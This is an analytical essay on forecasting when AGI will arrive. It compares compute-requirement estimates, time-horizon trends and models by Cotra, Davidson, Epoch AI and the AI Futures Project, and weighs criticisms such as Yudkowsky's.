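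Intermediate results that can be checked separately can save even more trials. Finding 60 bits all at once takes about 10^18 trials. If a searcher can find and confirm the first 30 bits before looking for the other 30, the total falls to about two billion. For this reason, Solomonoff wanted to train machines on sequences of problems, with only a short search needed to get from each solution to the next. AI researchers have had similar intermediate results to work with, since they could test convolution on photographs and attention on translation long before anyone could test an AGI.

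None of this gives a number for R, because nobody knows T or P for AGI. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff warns that the bound can be finite but very large. For a program of 1,000 bits, about the length of a sentence, it is around 10^301 trials. Developers also don't search blindly. They use gradient descent, which uses every example to calculate which way to adjust each parameter, whereas universal search only tests whether a program passes. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) reworks Levin's guarantees for language models, which can spend extra computation at inference to solve problems they did not meet in training. Its theory describes how useful knowledge is but, again, not how much of it AGI needs.

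### A claim that no machine can learn a mind

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem which, if the paper's interpretation of it is correct, implies that R is astronomically large for every method that learns from data. The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect samples of the situations people meet and of what they do in them. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. The method only has to produce, some of the time, a program that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

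The paper claims to prove that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the length of the situations' descriptions. The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A player gets sample inputs labelled 0 or 1 and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable. But if Ingenia had a fast learning method, a player could run it on the samples and test the result on fresh ones. If the result did better than chance, the first case would be true. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the fast method can't exist, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" for human cognition.

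The argument fails at the step from the puzzle to people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the player needs a method that can learn from any efficiently generated samples, whereas Ingenia needs only one that can learn from human behaviour, a particular and highly structured source. Human chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess. If we replace "human behaviour" with "labels of ImageNet photographs", the rest of the proof stays the same and shows that machines can't learn to classify those photographs, although they have done so since 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

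The theorem does show that some efficiently generated patterns are too hard for any efficient method to learn, as computer scientists already believed. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, show that it contains such patterns, and account for methods that suit their subject, as convolution suits images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning a mind is tractable, and nobody else has proved it. His reply has since appeared in the journal that published the original paper.

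Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process can produce human-level language users in a feasible time, then their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident, unless problems that computer scientists think are hard turn out to be easy. The argument answers a broader claim than the theorem makes, because the theorem concerns learning by sampling human behaviour, and evolution did not learn that way. It also does not rule out that Earth was simply lucky, which was a concern of critics of the evolution anchor.

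Even a repaired theorem would not determine R. Intractability describes how the computation required grows as situations get more complex, but a forecaster needs to know how much is required at the complexity of human professional work.

### A trillion times more computing power

A second approach is to consider what methods that already work would do with far more computing power. In the thought experiment "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" (OOMs are orders of magnitude), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines that computers suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016. Researchers then work for five years with the ideas of the time, and projects that in reality used about 10^23 FLOP can use 10^35. Kokotajlo describes five things that people might build.

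- A game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on all 30,000 or so games in a large online shop, and on predicting text and video.
- A language model with 10^17 parameters that calls other programs, writes new ones and splits large tasks among copies of itself, with selection among thousands of such organisations.
- A simulated world in which intelligence evolves. Cotra's figure for evolution is 10^41 FLOP, so this project would have to be a million times more efficient.
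- Engineering software that designs and tests machines in very detailed simulations.
- Simulated brains, copied roughly from scans and then improved by selection. One costs about 10^17 FLOP/s to run.

Kokotajlo then puts the chance that at least one of them would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did at 90%, or 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution put only about half its probability below 10^35 FLOP, so he argues for an earlier date than hers. He estimates that even an answer of 80% would bring her median forward by about ten years.

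The weakest step in the argument is from the projects to their effects. Critics noted that readers already know how much computing power the projects would use, but the descriptions give few reasons to believe in the results. For example, one commenter calculated that applying the brain project's procedure to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about $3, yet he knew of nobody who had simulated a worm that way. Kokotajlo answered that small brains are harder to imitate per neuron, because each neuron matters more, and that he needed only something that works like a brain, not a faithful copy. That may be right, but it is a guess, because nobody had done the experiment. Another commenter, an aerospace engineer, said that many of his own problems are held up by a lack of measurements rather than by slow simulations.

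Kokotajlo later conceded that scaling laws might stop holding, and put the chance that they would do so within the first six orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%. Grok 4's training compute covers more than three of those orders, counting from 10^23, and better algorithms have added the equivalent of roughly two or three more. Scaling has continued, and language models that use tools, write programs and divide work among copies are now ordinary products, so his second project looks much less fanciful than it did.

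### From scaling laws to an indistinguishable paper

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to replace this kind of intuition with a calculation, which they called the direct approach. (A different Barnett catalogued innovations in pretraining.) They reasoned that if experts can't distinguish a model's scientific papers from human ones, the model can do the work of writing them. They then used a scaling law to estimate how much computing power such a model would need.

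The link between the two is the reducible error, a model's excess over the unavoidable minimum. It equals the average evidence per token that an ideal observer gets about whether a human or the model wrote the text. With an excess of 0.01 in natural units, the odds shift by a factor of e^0.01 per token and reach 9 to 1 after about 220 tokens. People notice less than an ideal observer, so they need more text by some slowdown factor s. If a model has to fool an expert for k tokens, then

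permitted excess error = s × ln(odds) / k.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives values for these quantities. Its 80% interval for k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600. The median for s is 53, so the ideal observer gets about 400 tokens, and at odds of 9 to 1 the permitted excess is 2.2/400 = 0.0055. By the same formula, Chinchilla's excess was about 0.23, about forty times larger. The model that meets the target with the least compute has about 10^15 parameters and trains on 2 × 10^18 tokens, which takes about 10^34 FLOP.

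Epoch AI treats such figures as soft upper bounds, because there may be ways to reason well that need less computing power than imitating human reasoning so closely. It therefore shrinks every estimate's distance from 10^25 FLOP to five-sevenths of its original size on a logarithmic scale, which lowers 10^34 to about 3 × 10^31. In the discussion of *A compute based framework for thinking about the future*, Barnett gives a similar estimate of his own, centred near 10^32 FLOP for 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

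The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. In this scaling law, the compute needed is inversely proportional to the permitted excess raised to the power of 1/0.34 + 1/0.28 = 6.5, so a tenfold error in k or s changes the answer by 6.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor "perhaps the most subjective" input. Its staff chose it in an internal poll, and moving from their 15th percentile (10) to their 85th (290) lowers the unadjusted requirement by almost ten orders of magnitude. Moving across the interval for k changes the requirement by thirteen. The method uses a measured scaling law instead of the brain, but its range is nearly as wide as that of the biological anchors.

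It's also doubtful that imitation is the right test. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an early post on the approach, objected that a scaling law for internet text may not hold for science. He added that important papers differ from all earlier ones, so a perfect imitator might only repeat what people already know. The reply largely accepted such criticisms. The test may also be too strict. Developers now train models by rewarding correct answers as well as by imitation, so a model might do good research long before its prose could fool anyone for 21,000 tokens. And it's unlikely that anyone will follow the formula as far as 2 × 10^18 tokens, because that is nearly 20 million for every person who has ever lived.

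### From time horizons to a requirement

Time horizons come closer to measuring useful work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success against the logarithm of those human times, using mostly software tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

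To estimate R from horizons, a forecaster has to choose the horizon that would amount to AGI and work out how much computing power would reach it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long when methods stayed the same. At that rate, going from 16 hours to a month of work (about 167 hours) would take 2.3 orders of magnitude more compute, and going to a working year (2,000 hours) would take 4.7. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute Mythos took to train, but if it was 10^27 FLOP, R with current methods would be between about 2 × 10^29 and 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

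Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, offers another way to extend the series. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the horizon doubled about six times between them, or once every four points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. If that rate held, its horizon would be about 64 hours. METR has not published a measurement to check this estimate, and two models are too few to show whether the rate is constant.

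METR's tasks are no longer long enough to settle the question, as METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present set. In March 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which the figures from *Time Horizon 1.1* do not include. But a 20% error in the starting horizon changes the estimate of R by only about a fifth of an order of magnitude. The required success rate affects the estimate much more. Employers expect professionals to succeed more than half the time, and if a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth as long as at 50%, requiring 80% adds 1.6 orders of magnitude.

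Nobody knows whether any horizon on tasks of this kind amounts to AGI. If people can divide most year-long projects into week-long parts, a model with a horizon of a few weeks might be enough. But a model could complete very long, well-specified programming tasks and still be poor at work where nobody can define success in advance.

### What the absence of AGI rules out

Every large training run also tests R. If a run does not produce AGI, R is probably greater than the computing power that run used. The effect on a forecast is easiest to calculate with a simple prior (the probabilities a forecaster starts with).

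Someone in 2020 might have thought AGI would need between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP with that year's methods, roughly the range from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all of evolution. A log-uniform prior over this range gives each of its 17 orders of magnitude the same probability, 1/17 or about 5.9%.

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms had improved threefold a year for five years, they were 3^5 = 243 times better, so in 2020 methods the run was equivalent to

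5 × 10^26 × 243 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

No AGI appeared, which rules out values of R below about 10^29. About 11.9 orders of magnitude remain, so the chance that R lies in the next one is 1/11.9, or 8.4%. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, the field covers 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, which would make the chance of AGI in the next year about 10%.

The upper end of the prior affects the result at least as much as the evidence does. If the forecaster had ruled out anything above 10^35, the evidence would have raised the chance for the next order of magnitude from 9% to 17%. If they had allowed for an unlucky evolution and gone up to 10^47, it would have raised the chance from 4.3% to 5.6%. The prior also assumes that the methods of 2020 would work at some scale within the range. Cotra gave a 10% chance that they would need more than her evolution anchor, and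 setting aside 10% of the prior for that possibility lowers the forecaster's final figure from 8.4% to 7.2%.

Applying the multiplier means assuming that progress measured on text and benchmarks carries over to AGI at the same rate and at every scale. The chance is 7.6% if progress is 1.7-fold a year and 10.8% if it is tenfold. The chance varies little because even a large change in the rate adds or removes only a few of the 17 orders of magnitude.

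The calculation also assumes that any run with enough computing power would produce AGI, which is probably its least realistic assumption. A developer may have enough computing power and still train on the wrong data, or need several more years of engineering. If there was only an even chance that a sufficient run would have produced AGI by now, the range below 10^29 keeps half its probability. The chance for the next order of magnitude is then 6.9%, and there is an 18% chance that the computing power is already sufficient. The direct approach makes a similar but gentler correction. It assumes that AGI may arrive at any moment and is more likely to at larger scales, so a year without it at 10^25 FLOP lowers the probability of small requirements but does not rule them out.

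### Does any system already count as AGI?

All of this assumes that AGI has not arrived, which became disputed in 2026. Much of the dispute was about GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects every model to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. In March the best model had scored below 1%.

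In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI claims that the model "saturates" the test. The newspaper Expansión covered the debate under a headline announcing that AGI had arrived, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra qualified, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the surrounding software. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the economic effects depend on what the whole system can do. A stronger objection to calling Astra AGI is that solving unfamiliar games is a small part of professional work.

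If AGI means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at a professional's level, the evidence suggests that Astra and its rivals are not AGI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but a system that can do essentially all cognitive work should not need this much help.

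If a looser definition counts Astra as AGI, R has already fallen to or below the computing power OpenAI used, so Astra's training run sets an upper limit on R instead of a lower one. Forecast dates also depend on the definition. In July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first fully general one.

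## How have forecasting models combined the factors, and how have they fared?

The formula T = G/(h + a) needs only three numbers. Forecasting models of the 2020s replace some of them with probability distributions, let the rates change over time, or let AI speed up its own development. They measure hardware in much the same way and differ most in what they assume for R, the computing power that AGI requires.

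### Cotra's distribution over the requirement

Cotra's 2020 model estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI model. It starts with the computation that training would require given 2020's knowledge, estimated as a weighted mixture of her biological anchors. It then lowers each anchor as algorithms improve, within a set limit for each.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Halving time | Largest possible fall |
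|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, short samples | 15% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium samples | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, long samples | 20% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
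| More than any of these | 10% | – | – | – |

To estimate what a developer could afford, she projected that spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. For each year, the model adds up the probabilities of all the requirements that a developer could meet by then.

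According to Epoch AI's summary, this gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance by later ones, because researchers would probably have found routes by then that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

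The model treats its starting requirement as R at 2020's level of knowledge. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, doubts that the estimate was tied to 2020. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given the same answer 20 years earlier or later. This is a serious problem because the model then subtracts the progress made since 2020. If someone had reached the same figure in 2010 and algorithms had improved threefold a year, the requirement would already have been almost five orders of magnitude lower by 2020.

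### Davidson's feedback from automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff speeds keeps a compute requirement but drops the assumption that algorithms and hardware improve at fixed rates. He defines AGI as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means a firm could profitably use the AI for the task after less than a year of engineering. His median estimate of the requirement is 10^36 FLOP with early-2020s methods.

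He also had to estimate when AI would start to help with research. In his central case, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, needs 10^32 FLOP of effective compute, a ten-thousandth of what AGI needs. Between those points, the share of tasks rises with effective compute. AI that can do more tasks adds to the research effort on chips and algorithms, and its commercial value attracts more investment. Both increase effective compute, which lets AI do still more tasks. Research has diminishing returns, as in the production function for ideas, so this feedback doesn't necessarily keep accelerating.

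The date of AGI therefore depends on how hard partial automation is as well as on R. If R stays the same but AI can do 20% of the tasks much earlier, it has longer to speed up the remaining research. In Davidson's model, shortening the period between 20% and 100% automation by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

According to summaries of the model, its original forecast was about 2040 or 2043, roughly a decade earlier than Cotra's. Epoch AI later built a related model, GATE, which bases its requirement on the same kind of anchor and gives 2034 with its median settings.

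### Multiplying conditions and counting failures

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*, express the requirement as a price. AGI must do nearly all human work, including physical work, for no more than a person costs. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. People must invent the algorithms for AGI (60%) and a way for it to learn faster than humans do (40%). Running it must cost less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker (16%). Industry must build good, cheap robots (60%) and enormously expand the supply of chips and power (46%). These five probabilities multiply to 1.1%. The other five conditions are that none of regulation, deliberate caution about AI, war, pandemics or depressions derails the work. Their combined probability is 38%, which brings the estimate for transformative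 AGI by 2043 to 0.4%.

Leaving out robots, since AGI as defined here needs only cognitive ability, raises this to 0.7%. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each is conditional on the earlier steps, but that is hard to judge. If people had already found the algorithms and a fast way for AI to learn, for example, investors would pay for many more chips. Doubling the three lowest probabilities raises the original estimate eightfold, to 3%, and setting all ten to 90% gives 35%. Nobody can score the forecast before 2043, but its low probability depends on many estimates being right at once.

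Davidson had earlier tried to do without a compute requirement altogether. His *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021) treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI and did not. If the first trial had probability p and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (n + 1/p).

Davidson chose p, the chance of success on the first trial, by looking at other ambitious research projects and technologies. With p = 1/300 and 64 yearly failures by 2020, the chance of AGI is 1 in 364 for the next year and about 4% for the years to 2036. He also tried counting trials by research effort and by computing power, which grow much faster than the number of years elapsed. His overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

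This method is a useful starting point for someone who knows nothing about how AI works, but it ignores almost everything people have learned since. If each year without AGI counts as one failure, six more failures lower the estimated annual chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, whether AI made no progress in those years or advanced from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra.

### Taking the requirement from existing systems

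The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the compute requirement from a trend in what AI can already do, rather than from the brain. The group, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also produced AI 2027. The model extends METR's time horizons as a function of effective compute. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could replace a developer's entire programming staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder, and the trend gives the effective compute needed to reach that horizon.

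After that, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose experiments and learn from them. In the model, AI with the taste of the best human researchers can replace all the humans doing AI research. The milestone closest to AGI comes later, when AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project calls its step from research ability to general ability very rough.

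Uncertainty about the horizon AGI requires is a form of the uncertainty about R. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether AI would need a horizon of 100 years. A hundred working years is about 1,200 times as long as a working month. If ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found, the 100-year horizon would need almost seven orders of magnitude more compute than the one-month horizon.

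That calculation assumes a constant slope. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer a trend that steepens, so that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. They argue that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite, which cannot happen under a steady exponential trend. With Kokotajlo's settings, the steepening trend gives an Automated Coder in about 2029, compared with 2034 for the steady one. The steady trend gives 2030 if the horizon keeps doubling every four months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, so the faster rate had continued into 2026.

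The group's earlier model, published with AI 2027 in April 2025, predicted AI that could outperform a company's best programmers in 2027 or 2028. With Lifland's median settings, the new model gives December 2031, five years later than the most direct equivalent in the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed two of those years to a smaller boost from automated research before that milestone. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI would help. Another year came from including the compute needed for experiments, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from revised settings, mostly for time horizons. So the forecast changed more because the group corrected its model than because AI had fallen short of its expectations. Lifland had already guessed 2030 when the old model gave 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

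### Checking the growth rates

Nobody can yet check a forecast date for AGI, but the growth of effective compute since 2020 is open to measurement. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the writer Scott Alexander scores it using a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in February 2025. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data give 10.7-fold. The observed figure combines 3.6-fold growth in training compute with threefold progress in algorithms. (That 3.6 appears twice seems to be a coincidence.)

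GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra put about half her probability below 10^35, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. Closing it takes

12 / log10(3.6) = 22 years, or 12 / log10(10.7) = 12 years.

Counting from 2020, these waits end in 2042 and 2032.

However, 2042 is ten years before Cotra's median, so 3.6 can't be the average growth rate in her forecast. For the years after 2025, she assumed 1.41-fold annual growth in spending, 1.32-fold growth in computation per dollar and, for most anchors, 1.26- to 1.41-fold progress in algorithms. Multiplied together, these give about 2.4- to 2.6-fold growth a year. This agrees with Crox's own comparison, which gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model and 12-fold for Epoch AI's data. At 2.5-fold a year, 12 orders of magnitude take 30 years, which gives a date of 2050. Both forecasts therefore underestimated growth by more than Alexander's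 figures suggest.

The error could be larger still, because algorithms may be improving more than threefold a year. Epoch AI still used the threefold rate in its review of 2025, but some estimates for the frontier are much higher. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same 12 orders of magnitude take nine years.

### How Cotra arrived at a slow rate

Most of the error in Cotra's forecast comes from her estimate of algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component of her model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which also reported that the computing needed for linear programming halved every 13 months, and from Christiano's interpretation of Grace's study of six fields.

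She then chose slower rates than most of this evidence implied, partly because she distrusted narrow benchmarks. She also thought that a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total computing power it required halved. That was reasonable, but language models later gained many abilities from the same improvements.

Alexander's figures make it possible to separate the effects of these choices. He attributes to Cotra and Davidson a figure of 1.3-fold yearly progress in algorithms, which leaves 2.8-fold for compute.

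| Growth in compute | Progress in algorithms | Years for 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 1.3× | 22 |
| 2.8× | 1.7×, the AlexNet rate | 18 |
| 2.8× | 3× | 13 |
| 3.6× | 3× | 12 |

Four of the ten years of error came from adjusting the AlexNet rate, five from the difference between that rate and the one later measured for language models, and about one from hardware.

Two critics had noticed the weakness. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist mainly argued that Cotra's result depended on Moore's law continuing, but added that her forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn expected faster progress than Cotra had assumed, although he wrote two years later, with more data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute.

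The table shows that a forecaster who considered 1.3-, 1.7- and threefold progress equally likely would have had to consider waits of 13, 18 and 22 years equally likely too. Cotra's range for R spanned more than 13 orders of magnitude, which made her forecast look very cautious, but it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

Some readers suspect that Cotra's result reflected what sounded reasonable in 2020, and that she would have adjusted another assumption if the algorithmic rate had been higher. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040 by changing several other assumptions, so the model could produce different answers. Alexander doubts these readers' explanation because Hernandez and Brown's study was almost the only relevant measurement she could have used, but neither side can show what she would have done with better data.

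### Was the growth rate the only mistake?

Cotra's model limits how far algorithmic progress can reduce the compute requirement. The anchor she weighted most heavily could fall only a thousandfold, from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, and algorithms improving threefold a year would reach that limit in a little over six years. Alexander's conclusion that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought her forecast very close to present ones holds if one simply divides 12 orders of magnitude by a growth rate, but it overlooks these limits.

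The rest would have to come from hardware. At the 1.9-fold yearly growth Cotra assumed, compute would rise from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 3 × 10^31 in about 2043. By then, even her slow rate of algorithmic progress would have reached most of the gain she allowed, so a faster rate hardly changes the date for this anchor. A forecast near 2030 requires lifting the limit on algorithmic progress as well as assuming a faster rate.

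Crox's recalculation lowers R as well as changing the growth rates. In Crox's account, the new growth rates move the date of AGI only from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower R accounts for the rest of the shift to 2030. Alexander, however, describes the recalculation as Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers.

Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development. In Davidson's model, AI needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from 1% of tasks to 100%. Crox counted up from the 2024 systems, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, and arrived at a requirement of 2 × 10^32 instead of 10^36. Lowering the requirement moves the date to 2032 on its own, and both changes together move it to late 2028. He then built central, fast and slow scenarios with different assumptions about future growth, and their average date was 2030.

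So a revised estimate of R contributed about half of the change. Crox acknowledges that this half is more debatable, because the 2.5% is a judgement within a range of 1% to 10%. He supported the figure with interviews and with tests in which AI agents matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task. But those tasks had clear scores, which much research lacks.

In his central scenario, AI could automate at least 10% of AI research and development by the end of 2025 and at least 20% by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo had earlier run Davidson's model with a requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP and got 4% in 2024 and 32% in 2026. Anthropic rated Claude as leading under 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Against these ratings, the forecasts for 2026 look good and those for earlier years look far too high. The comparison is loose because the models'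 figures cover tasks that AI could readily take over, while Anthropic's cover work that Claude leads under human supervision.

Crox underestimated the cost of hardware. In his central scenario, developers train the frontier models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion, but Amazon's site in New Carlisle had already cost $35 billion by September 2026.

### Agreement is not confirmation

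With corrected inputs, Cotra's and Davidson's models give dates close to those many forecasters now expect. This is good evidence that the original inputs were wrong, but not that the new dates are right, because no one has built AGI yet.

The forecasts are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet years ago, changed the values he disagreed with, and got a median of around 2030. He has since helped to produce some of the best-known current forecasts. Most forecasters also use the same measurements from Epoch AI and METR, so an error in those measurements would move many of their dates together.

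Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters are choosing parameters to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Both can be right, because a forecaster can learn from a model that their beliefs about spending, algorithms and R imply an earlier date than they had thought, without learning whether those beliefs are correct.

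The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a surprisingly good record. Since about 2000, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of it by 2028. Their forecasts have held up better than the scepticism that was common at the time, but so far only when judged against what people now expect rather than what has happened. Kurzweil's forecast can be tested soon, though Legg's will be harder to score because a 50% chance is compatible with either outcome.

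### Present forecasts and what separates them

Current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, partly because they concern different milestones.

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder | About 2029 |
| Crox, February 2025 | AI that can do all economic tasks | 2030 |
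| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 |

Experts as a group predict later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median of 2050 for AI experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought was 80% likely. The definition of AGI was demanding, since AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

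The wording of a question can change such answers by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. An AI that met the first description should also meet the second, so the 69-year difference mostly shows that respondents had not worked out a consistent view. The AI Futures Project gives little weight to expert surveys for this reason.

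Among forecasters who use explicit models, differences in R, the compute requirement, explain more of the spread in dates than differences in hardware assumptions do. Davidson's model gives about 2040 with a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, while Kokotajlo's run of the model with 3 × 10^29 FLOP gave 2028. Kokotajlo had also found that his largest disagreement with Cotra was over R. Algorithmic progress explained much of the difference between the forecasts of 2020 and today's, but most modellers have since adopted rates of threefold or more.

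The size of the compute requirement matters most if growth slows. Matching Grok 4's training run with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^29 FLOP. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from mid-2025 to mid-2030, and that afterwards spending on chips only keeps pace with the economy and algorithmic progress slows too. Growth then falls to 0.35 orders of magnitude (about 2.2-fold) a year, as in the earlier example where compute and algorithms are linked.

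| Requirement with 2020 methods | Date reached |
|---|---|
| 10^32 FLOP | 2028 |
| 10^34 FLOP | 2030 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 2035 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 2041 |
| 10^41 FLOP | 2050 |

Before the slowdown, a hundredfold increase in R adds two years, and afterwards it adds almost six. This helps explain why forecasts have long tails on the late side. In Lifland's distribution for the Automated Coder, the 10th percentile is mid-2027, five years before the median, and the 90th percentile is 2085, more than fifty years after it.

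In this example, even Cotra's estimate for all of evolution is reachable by 2050. A forecaster who expects AGI much later must think that growth will slow more sharply than it does here, that today's measure of algorithmic progress doesn't apply to AGI, or that no known method would produce AGI at any scale.

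## Does ignorance of one factor make the forecast worthless?

Yudkowsky would give no weight to any of these dates, however carefully the forecasters combined the factors. His argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* has four steps.

1. The date of AGI depends on the computing power available, the growth of knowledge, and the computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge.
2. Forecasters can graph the computing power available, but they have no graph of the other two.
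3. Ignorance of any one of the three is enough to invalidate a prediction of the date.
4. So a date built from a hardware trend and a guess at the rest should carry no weight, even as the centre of a wide range.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point. If aliens confirmed that the law was exactly true, people would know that the danger was growing, but they couldn't date the disaster, because nobody knows today's minimum. If someone guesses that it is 200 and the cleverest people score 190, the disaster is 15 years away under the law. That answer is only as good as the guess, and Yudkowsky thinks that combining guesses made in several ways would not improve it.

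The joke works against a single guess, but a range is harder to dismiss. Someone with good reason to put the minimum between 190 and 250 could say that the disaster will come within 90 years, with perhaps a one in six chance in the next 15. This sounds absurd only because nobody has any reason to choose 250. So the value of a forecast depends largely on whether forecasters have good reasons for the limits they put on R.

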